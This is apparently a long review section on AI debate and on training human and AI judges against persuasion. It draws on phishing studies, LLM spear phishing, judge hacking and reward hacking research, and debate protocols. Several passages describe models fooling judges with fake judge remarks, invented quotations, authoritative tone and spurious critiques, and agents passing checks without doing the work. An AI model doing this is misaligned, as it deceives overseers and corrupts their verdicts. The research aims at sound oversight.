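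Guo and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker has the same information about persuasion tactics as the people it targets. They had a language model write 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events, some without guidance and others with the researchers' guide to persuasion tactics, including which are most common and which tend to appear together. Another model, answering as 100 simulated US adults, rated how believable each claim was on a seven-point scale.

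The playbook helped the attacker a little. Average belief rose from 2.68 for claims written without guidance to 2.94 for the most convincing set. Fact-checked claims that had really circulated about the same events scored higher, at 3.13. When the simulated readers had the full briefing of tactics and reminder, belief in the most convincing set fell to about 2.36, which more than offset the attacker's gain.

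However, the briefing does not seem to have removed the attacker's advantage. Belief in the claims written with the playbook fell by about 0.58 points, close to the average fall of 0.60 across all 2,000 claims. If belief in the unguided claims fell by a similar amount, the playbook helped the attacker about as much against briefed readers as against unbriefed ones. The test included no true claims, so it could not show on its own whether readers had become better judges or merely more suspicious. In the earlier experiment, though, the same briefing had not lowered the models' belief in true claims.

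The attacker also did not adapt to the defence. It got no feedback on how briefed readers rated its claims, and it relied on tactics that the briefing covered. An adaptive attacker would have looked for tactics missing from the briefing, or disguised the ones it covered. Guo and colleagues used only simulated readers, partly because they did not want to show people so many deliberately persuasive falsehoods.

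None of the training experiments described so far compared debaters who practised against trained judges with debaters who practised against untrained ones. Michael and colleagues came closest, because their participants both argued and judged, so debaters could learn what judges looked for. But the study had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much of any gain judges made from practice the debaters undid.

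### Phishing at work

Phishing provides the closest evidence from outside the laboratory. Criminals send messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and they can keep changing the lure, the story that makes the message seem genuine. Many employers train their staff by sending harmless imitations and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The comparison with debate is loose, because employees read email between other tasks and no opponent points out the fraud. But the trials of this training are large and measure what people do when a lure arrives unannounced.

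*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of a large US healthcare organisation for eight months. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. The table lists five of the ten lures and the percentage of employees who clicked on each, averaged over the four trained groups.

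| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Building evacuation | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Dress code | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| Average of all ten lures | 13.8 | 12.0 |

Training cut clicks on the login lure by two thirds but barely reduced clicks on the vacation lure. An attacker who chose among the ten lures at random would have lost about an eighth of the clicks. An attacker who knew that the vacation lure worked best would have lost almost none, although the groups were small enough that the true loss could have been about two percentage points. As after course A in the invented example, average error fell but error on the strongest lure barely changed.

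The trial probably underestimates what people could learn from a lesson they read properly. Only employees who clicked were shown a lesson, and over half of the lessons ended within ten seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than people who left one unfinished, though people who finish may be more careful to begin with. Debate judges would take the whole course as part of their job.

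Inattention may not be the whole explanation, because compulsory courses have not clearly done better. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company. Most had completed either a lecture with a quiz or the same material followed by practice in spotting suspicious emails. Neither course significantly changed how many people clicked on a later test email. The difficulty of the email mattered more. Seven per cent of people clicked on easy lures, which had obvious flaws and little connection to their work, and 15 per cent clicked on hard ones. The effect of training did not differ measurably between easy and hard lures. But only 462 people had no training, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found.

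Some of the benefit of phishing training may come from reminding people of the threat. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees, found that lessons given after someone clicked on a phishing email did not make people more resistant and could make them more susceptible. A later field study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), attributes the benefit of such training to the periodic reminder, since employees rarely read the lessons. A reminder doesn't mention specific tactics, so attackers cannot get around it simply by switching tactics. But debate judges already know that one side is defending a false answer, so a reminder would probably help them less.

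### Repeated and tailored attacks

An attacker whose first message fails can send another. In the trial by Ho and colleagues, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked in the first month, and 56 per cent clicked at least once within eight months. If every employee had been equally likely to click on each email, the average click rate of about 13 per cent would have led nearly two thirds of them to click at least once. The actual share was not far below that, so the failures did not come only from a small group of gullible people. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

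Sometimes the same tactic works again on the same person. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email, and so saw a lesson, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the paper estimates that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasive cues.

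One possible reason is that people who make a mistake and suffer no consequences become bolder. The effect largely disappeared when lessons dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts, or explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails, but it grew slightly when lessons showed an annotated copy of the email. These estimates depend on statistical adjustments, because the university did not randomly choose who saw a lesson. Still, when judges have just fallen for a tactic and read an explanation, trainers should test them on the same tactic again rather than assume they will resist it.

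AI has made it easy to tailor a phishing email to each recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks people up online and writes each of them an email. In an early experiment with 101 people, 54 per cent of those who received the tool's emails clicked, the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for an ordinary phishing email. The tool could also use the results of earlier emails to improve later ones, which would make it an adaptive attacker, but the experiment did not compare trained recipients with untrained ones.

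In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted a much larger group, 7,741 staff at a German university who had received links to training materials at least a week earlier. About 4 per cent of people clicked when the email was generic, whether a person or an AI had written it. The rate was 10 per cent for emails that an AI had tailored, which cost about three cents each, and 24 per cent for 99 emails that a researcher had tailored by hand.

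In two campaigns at the same university in 2024, generic emails had drawn clicks from 5 and 7 per cent of people. The later fall to 4 per cent may mean that staff had learned to recognise such emails, in which case tailoring more than undid the gain from training. But the study had no untrained group, so the fall may have had another cause. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the effect of tailoring, because only people with public information online could receive a tailored email. When similar people received generic emails, between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent clicked, depending on the group.

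Tailoring seems to work partly by making an attack harder to recognize. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with a moderate knowledge of phishing found tailored AI emails more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. The more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. Someone who has learned to look for clumsy, impersonal messages may therefore find a tailored one reassuring.

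Other clues are harder to remove. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a survey in which people often distrusted requests to check a password or send a document, even when the message looked professional. They also noticed when a request that would normally come by phone or through an internal website arrived by email. A phisher can correct the spelling but still has to ask for something. A dishonest debater can give up jargon but still has to defend a false answer, which will usually leave some fact unexplained. Judges who learn to look for that fact may be harder to fool with a change of style than judges who learn to recognize manipulative language.

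### Using AI to find the tactics first

Trainers might be able to discover new tactics before an attacker uses them. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes doing this with AI, in repeated rounds:

1. Researchers train one AI, the persuader, to convince people of statements that the researchers know to be true or false. It may manipulate people if that helps.
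2. A second AI studies the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Trainers teach people to recognise the techniques, and train simpler AI systems, called detectors, to flag them.
4. The persuader trains again, this time against people who have a detector's help, and so has to look for techniques that the detector does not know.

The rounds continue until the persuader stops finding new techniques. Researchers would repeat the process for each new generation of AI, since a more capable system may find techniques that earlier ones could not.

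In the game with two tactics, this means teaching judges about B once the attacker has switched to it. If they still remember the lesson on A, the attacker's success rate falls to 20 per cent, but if the new lesson makes them forget it, the attacker can go back to A and win 40 per cent of the time. Each round should therefore include tests on older techniques.

The proposal lists several weaknesses. Some techniques may be too complicated for people to understand, and others may work only in situations the tests did not include. The approach would not be enough against an AI far more intelligent than people. It would also miss manipulation by omission, such as never mentioning anything good about a group, although a debate opponent could supply the missing information. The persuader has to practise on statements that researchers can check, so it may never discover a technique that works only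 on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as disputed questions in philosophy.

The most serious objection is that the findings would help manipulators. The proposal itself compares the search to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. If a powerful technique leaked before defences were ready, criminals, advertisers, political campaigners and other AI systems that read about it could use it. Training people makes the problem worse because a course has to reveal at least part of the technique to everyone who takes it, while those who have not yet taken it remain exposed. A detector, by contrast, can use a description of the technique without publishing it.

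One reply, which the proposal adopts, is to keep the persuader in a secure test environment and never release a version trained to manipulate. Only the detectors would know about the new techniques, which should keep them ahead of the AI systems in general use. Judges could be a small exception to this secrecy, since they would be far fewer than the public and could study weakened examples instead of full instructions. But if the judges' lessons stayed secret, outside researchers could not easily check whether the lessons worked.

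Manipulators may also find the techniques anyway, in which case secrecy would mainly hinder defenders. This is a good argument for teaching familiar tactics, but a weaker one for teaching a technique that nobody would have found without the search. Guo and colleagues took their tactics from claims that had already circulated, but they still share their labelled data, prompts and generated claims only on request, because an organised collection could make the tactics easier to use.

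The search could also produce findings that are safer to share. The proposal distinguishes symmetric techniques, which persuade people of false statements almost as well as true ones, from asymmetric techniques, which work much better for true ones. Pointing to a fact that the other answer cannot explain, such as the wet weeks in the reservoir debate, is plausibly asymmetric. Trainers could teach judges to expect such arguments without giving manipulators much help. Dishonest debaters would then have a reason to imitate these arguments, so judges would also need practice in distinguishing facts that contradict an answer from facts that only seem to.

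## What happens when AI judges are trained or briefed against persuasion?

Nobody has yet let debaters practise at length against both trained and untrained people, but researchers can come close to that experiment with AI judges. They can train a debater against a language model over thousands of verdicts, change the judge, and see whether the debater learns to fool the changed judge with more practice. They can also restore the judge to its original state, so that two attackers start against the same opponent. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had an AI judge score every combination. That makes 50,000 verdicts on one question, which would take a person about two years of full-time work at five minutes per verdict.

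### The signature of judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The usual sign is that reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls. Researchers can see this only on questions whose answers they know, because on other questions they can't measure accuracy and rising reward looks like progress.

The August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a useful baseline because the judge never changed. The judge was a small model that could solve about two thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the single-player version, the judge ruled on each solution eight times, and the model in training was rewarded with the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the model in training also played the critic, and its reward in that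 role was the share of verdicts against the solution.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If a model writes 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.69. If the model then learns to disguise its mistakes so that the judge accepts 24 of the wrong solutions, the share of all solutions accepted rises from 69 to 87 per cent even though the model is no better at mathematics, while the coefficient falls to 0.14.

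Similarly, in the single-player version, reward rose while the coefficient and the model's accuracy fell. The model began to write in an authoritative tone and to add remarks that seemed to come from the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient held steady for much longer and peak accuracy rose slightly, closing 45 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the known answers.

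This result depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. The limit stopped debaters from exploiting the judge's preference for length but did not remove that preference. It also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Other weaknesses remained. At 150 words, the critic began using bold type and emphatic language, which occasionally let it dominate.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. Critics then easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver rebut the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level the ordinary judge reached with a critic.

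Debate does not always limit judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Arcadia Alignment had more encouraging results on ten programming questions, using selection instead of training. Picking the judge's favorite from up to 20 solutions raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed that effect, and also picking the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference.

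### Does a more capable judge hold out longer?

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. That could be because of the gap between them or simply because the judge is weak. If the gap is the cause, any improvement in the judge would lose its value as debaters improved.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small models on school mathematics problems against a range of judges. The judges stayed fixed during training. In one of the 12 pairings, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 per cent while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

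The judge's own ability predicted how badly the model would eventually fool it. Wang measured this as the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge came to accept:

*h* = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀)

Here *F* is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *F*₀ is that share at the start. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended with a lower *h* (rank correlation −0.69). A large size advantage over the model gave less protection than this ability did. A judge 6.3 times the size of its model reached an *h* of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than a more capable judge only 4.9 times the size of its model.

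Twelve pairings are too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and only one had a judge smaller than the model, which is closer to debate's intended use. A judge's size was also a poor predictor of its resistance. Three judges of roughly the same size, from different developers, ended with *h* at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same model. Even the most resistant of them accepted a fluent solution whose last line gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

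An attacker can exploit a weakness only after finding it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge that accepted any answer with a particular flaw in its format. One model began to exploit this weakness at step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which the researchers had not primed to write such answers, produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the weakness, even though the judge's worst-case error was the same in both cases.

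### Telling the judge to be sceptical

The easiest way to change an AI judge is to give it new instructions, but these can backfire. One model in the experiment by Guo and colleagues judged worse when given a list of persuasion tactics without a reminder that an argument's wording does not determine whether it is true.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) reports a similar problem with sceptical instructions for judging computer programs. The original instructions told the judge to treat the author's defence of a program as biased, work through an example, find a concrete failure before rejecting the program, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. The researchers then removed all four instructions and had the judge rule again on the same material, so the debaters could not respond to the change.

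The table shows the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right programs and wrong ones. A perfect score is 1.

| What the judge read | Smaller judge, sceptical | Smaller judge, plain | Larger judge, sceptical | Larger judge, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Program and author's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Program and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
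| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

The sceptical instructions lowered the smaller judge's score by about 0.08 when it was given only one side's arguments. They made little difference when there was a critic or when the judge was larger. In transcripts the researchers examined, the judge had invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and used them to overrule correct answers. Because all four instructions changed together, the experiment cannot show which one caused the drop.

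A critic can also make a judge less careful. When one AI judge heard only the author, it checked the program for itself in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts. After a debate, it did so in 31 per cent, and in the rest it mostly summarised what the debaters had told it. Debate did not improve this judge's score.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the kind of inoculation that psychologists give people. Five models read 196 false notices, such as requests for a payment or a password, and 196 genuine ones, rated the credibility of each, and could then act on it with simulated tools. The researchers tested every model without help, with a plain warning, and with a warning that included refuted examples of misleading text.

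The warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. Adding examples never improved on the warning alone. With the warning, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on fewer false notices, down from 29 to 7 per cent, but its correct actions on genuine notices also fell, from 89 to 48 per cent. A debate judge that changed in this way would reject many honest arguments.

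Examples from one topic worked about as well on other topics. This may not show that their benefit transfers, because if the examples add nothing to the warning, their topic would not be expected to matter. The test of transfer also used AI-written texts that were not clearly false. Kanaan and colleagues checked 150 of them and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none demonstrably false.

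Depending on the model, the AIs acted on between 27 and 99 per cent of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy. A debate judge that rates each claim before choosing a winner could likewise rely on claims it had rated untrustworthy. The study used fixed attacks, and Kanaan and colleagues say adaptive attacks still need to be tested.

### Training on misleading arguments

Kanaan and colleagues got larger effects by retraining two of the models on 249 false notices, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine ones, each paired with the right action. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, including fraudulent text messages. The first two columns show how often each model took the harmful action when it had to rate the message's credibility first. The last column shows the rate after training when the model wasn't asked for a rating.

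| Model | Before training | After training | After training, no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 27% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 16% | 44% |

Training on invented notices also protected against real attacks, but much of that protection disappeared without the question asking for a credibility rating. After that question, Gemma handled only 84 per cent of genuine requests correctly, compared with 99 per cent for a version trained only on genuine examples. The attacks did not change in response to the training.

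In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on debates themselves. Their system, ScamCourt, decides whether an online video is a scam. A prosecution and a defence argue from the same video, and a program checks that their quotations are real. The judge still has to work out whether the quotations support the conclusion, much as in the reservoir debate, where both sides quoted the records accurately.

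The debaters had to learn from videos with known labels, and they might argue differently about those videos than about new ones. To keep this from distorting the judge's training, the researchers split the training videos in half, trained one debater on each half, and had it argue about the other. The judge learned from these debates, from others written by the language model GPT-5.5, and from some videos without a debate.

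The table compares this judge with the same model before training and with a version trained on videos and correct labels but no debates. The last two columns show how often a misleading argument overturned a correct verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy without a misleading argument | Overturned, one side heard | Overturned, both sides heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 82.3% | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen, trained on labels | 92.7% | 12.9% | 3.3% |
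| Qwen, trained on debates | 93.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| GLM, untrained | 83.8% | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| GLM, trained on labels | 92.9% | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| GLM, trained on debates | 94.4% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

The accuracy figures for the debate-trained judges include a debate between ScamCourt's own debaters.

Training on labels made Qwen more accurate, but its right verdicts became easier to overturn when it heard only the misleading side. It still ended up right more often than the untrained version (in roughly 81 per cent of cases compared with 75), not counting mistakes that the misleading arguments happened to correct. Training on debates improved both accuracy and resistance. Hearing the other side also helped every judge in the table, including the untrained ones.

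But the attackers did not adapt to the trained judges. GPT-5.5 wrote three misleading arguments for each test video, and an untrained copy of Qwen picked the one most likely to fool it. Selecting arguments that fool the untrained judge may make training look better than it is. The debate-trained judges had also read many other arguments by GPT-5.5. A debater that practised against a trained judge might find arguments that worked much more often.

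Training on a wider range of examples may help more than training on a larger number. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a search for short pieces of text that make AI judges approve wrong answers. Researchers sorted these exploits into nine types and retrained a judge on a selection that covered all of them. In another fixed test, using exploits held back from training, wrongful approvals fell from 30.4 to 10.0 per cent. Training on examples drawn from the same collection without regard to type left the rate at about 32 per cent.

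### Letting the attacker learn again

A fairer test lets the attacker practise after the judge has changed. Prover–verifier games train both sides, with one model writing solutions and another checking them. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used these games to teach models to write solutions that a small verifier could check. Training a model to be easy to check can make it worse at solving problems, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses this by splitting the work between two models. One finds the answer, and the other turns it into a proof that the verifier can follow. A "sneaky" version of the second model tries to write a convincing proof of a wrong answer.

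At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the verifier provably accepts good proofs and rejects bad ones. The result therefore covers an attacker who adapts, but it does not guarantee that training will reach such an equilibrium.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to retraining a judge against its attacker. The judge is a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It stays fixed and keeps its weaknesses. A model called the Hacker learns to exploit them, and an Auditor learns to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity, while the Hacker learns to evade it. The Auditor then controls which answers can earn reward when another model trains. An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress hacking on others.

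*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on deliberately misleading inputs to strengthen them, then trained new language models against the original and strengthened versions. The language models trained against the strengthened versions stayed closer to their starting behaviour, and an AI judge preferred their answers. This suggests that the strengthened reward models were harder to exploit, even for a language model that kept learning. But the AI judge could have weaknesses of its own.

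Repeated repairs can make a judge too strict. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) addresses this problem in programs that check whether AI agents have completed a task. One agent, the hacker, tries to pass the check without doing the work, and another, the fixer, changes the program to block any exploit that succeeded. A third agent, the solver, then does the task honestly, and the researchers keep the change only if the solver still passes. When they used a simpler test with a single reference solution, the fixer blocked a legitimate programming tool along with the exploits.

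The loop stops when the hacker's attempts fail, and the researchers then call the task robust "against the current hacker". Training for debate judges could use the same safeguard by keeping a new lesson only if honest debaters still win. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and a model that learn together may settle into shared errors, with the hacking better hidden. It suggests continuing to compare the evaluator's scores with an outside source of human preferences, or making their competition more rigorous.

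The strongest resistance to a continuing attack came from changing how the judge worked. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Many of the wrong answers also fooled models from other developers, and 55 per cent got past a panel of three.

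Telling the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped, and it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging cut that figure to 1.2 per cent. When Zhou then trained the model with this independent judge, the judge accepted no wrong answers, even though the model kept learning from its verdicts.

The reason is simple. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake:

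share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − *s*

Here *s* is the judge's accuracy when it solves those problems alone. The limit on worst-case error was about 7 per cent in this experiment. It holds however persuasive the attacker's explanation is, as long as the judge has settled on its answer independently. Few of the other methods limit worst-case error at all.

But the ceiling is low only if the judge can usually solve the problem alone, and debate is meant for problems the judge cannot solve. A judge with a 40 per cent chance of finding the answer alone could still accept up to 60 per cent of wrong answers, and would reject many right ones. The method may be more useful for small steps within a debate. In the reservoir example, a judge could decide how rain should affect the water level in a drought before reading either side's explanation of the wet weeks.

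### What carries over to people

A debater cannot test thousands of drafts on the same person, who would get tired, remember earlier arguments and become suspicious. This makes it harder to learn one person's weaknesses. The protection is weaker if developers train debaters against a model that imitates human verdicts, because exploits that work on the model may also work on people.

Some exploits would probably fool people too. A reader in a hurry might miss the wrong sum at the end of a fluent solution, just as the AI judge did. Zhou cites 2025 research by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Other exploits look specific to machines, since a person would probably notice if a solution included fake remarks from the judge.

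The figures for AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how often or how quickly a debater would fool people. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the same kind of debate made people more accurate but gave AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings.

People and AI judges also learn differently. ScamCourt's judge trained on 5,290 videos, while participants in the hidden-story debates gave about 22 verdicts each. People may need far fewer examples, because they can sometimes learn a general lesson from one well-explained mistake. But the inoculation studies found that people also forget, whereas a trained model doesn't change until someone trains it again.

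The experiments on AI judges are more useful as a source of ideas to test on people. Researchers could check whether practice with right answers alone makes human judges easier to mislead when they hear only one side, as it did with Qwen. They could also have people commit to an answer before reading a debate, but this might have the opposite effect to the one Zhou found, because someone who writes down a mistaken view might be more reluctant to give it up.

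## Which judging errors does training leave, and what else can reduce them?

Training can only prevent mistakes that the judge could have avoided. A judge who reads a page of jargon about drought has enough information to see that it does not explain the wet weeks. But training cannot help when the debate never reveals the decisive fact, or when the people who write the course share the judge's error and would teach it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make a similar distinction in *AI alignment is a human problem*, where they list biased judgement and lack of expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

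### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The researchers stopped several dishonest tricks by changing the rules, but they could not stop the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a planned bridge will hold. It will not, but the dishonest debater uses a 200-step calculation to argue that it will. The honest debater has studied many failed bridges and recognises the same signs in this one, but cannot find the wrong step. If only one step is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Now suppose the bridge is safe and the calculation is correct, but the dishonest debater says there must be a mistake somewhere.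 The judge checks ten steps and finds nothing wrong, as would probably happen in the first debate, so the two debates look almost the same to the judge.

A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaws are. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. If the debater does this many times, some of the claims will be false, and together they can support almost anything. The opponent in the prime-counting example could always point to the wrong half of the range, but only because the theory assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power.

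Judges could learn to distrust any argument that a single wrong step would overturn, but they would then distrust many honest arguments too. When Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest physics arguments, each already had about 30 steps when the map was less than half finished. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74 per cent sure of the conclusion.

Later protocols address the problem by ruling against fragile arguments, including true ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is. An honest estimator provably wins on average against an obfuscated argument without much more computing power than its opponent. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove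 a stronger result that holds for every question, using a rule that a debater loses if the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts.

An honest debater can win under these rules only if a sturdier argument supports the true answer. Both proofs also assume that people answer the final, simple questions correctly. Li and colleagues' "worst-case" guarantee covers every question and every debater strategy, but not the judge's mistakes.

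### Beliefs that judges bring with them

Random errors, such as misreading a sentence when tired, tend to cancel out over many verdicts. Systematic errors push many judges toward the same wrong answer on the same kind of question, so collecting more verdicts doesn't correct them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error.

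In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied prior beliefs by recruiting 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before and after questioning AI debaters or a single AI adviser, these judges decided whether claims about the disease were true. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
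|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Mainstream judges did worse after consultancy mainly because they gave up right answers. When the adviser argued against a right answer, only 39.5 per cent of them kept it. Adding an opponent reduced these errors, with judges switching from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies.

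Debate was less effective when judges began confident in a wrong answer. Those who began with little confidence in their wrong answer corrected themselves in 62 per cent of debates, while those who began with at least 70 per cent confidence did so in only a third.

People can also become attached to an answer that an AI has just given them. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. The freelancers would have done as well by accepting all its answers, since after their research they were right 74 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent if they also had a list of AI-written questions to guide them.

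Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, including wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for right ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation. But finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Suppose a judge thinks an argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, then checks it and finds nothing. If the check would catch a flaw 80 per cent of the time, the chance that the argument is flawed falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If it would catch one only 5 per cent of the time, as with the bridge calculation, the chance falls to 49 per cent.

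Judges could learn this rule, and some of the games described earlier seem to reduce confirmation bias. But a judge who applied the rule perfectly to the bridge calculation would still know only that a flaw might remain.

Reading a case for each answer may help judges a little. In a smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who could consult a weaker model were right 69 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75 per cent). Those who also read a short AI-written case for each answer were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Neither experiment tested a full debate.

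### When voting helps

If judges hold different mistaken beliefs, a panel might correct them. Carro and colleagues tested this in their experiments with 507 people, in which single judges had become more accurate after a debate. After the experiments, they formed 72 panels, each combining the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate. With a majority vote, panel accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

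Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting. In a larger pool of verdicts from the debate and discussion experiments, individuals were right 61.3 per cent of the time. Majority voting was about one percentage point more accurate than that and weighted voting about four, but with only 72 panels, either difference could easily be due to chance.

Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Judges who discussed the debate in small groups were right 63.0 per cent of the time beforehand and 62.2 per cent afterwards. Those who discussed it with two AI models went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the change was not significant.

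The panels' accuracy depended heavily on what their members believed at the start. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83.3 per cent of the time when most members had begun with the right general view of the topic, but only 41.7 per cent of the time, worse than chance, when most had begun with the wrong one.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why voting can work in both directions. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

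3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three judges make independent errors and decide by majority vote, the panel is right 78 per cent of the time when each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, but only 35 per cent when each is right 40 per cent of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI stock forecasts, shows that as the judges' errors become more alike, the panel's advantage shrinks until it does no better than one member.

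The table shows how often the judge or panel would reach the wrong verdict in three situations where a false dilemma succeeds 40 per cent of the time overall.

| Who makes the mistake | Random judge | Best single judge | Panel of 3 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge, by chance, on any question | 40 | 40 | 35 | 2 |
| Two judges in five, every time | 40 | 0 | 35 | 2 |
| Every judge, on two questions in five | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

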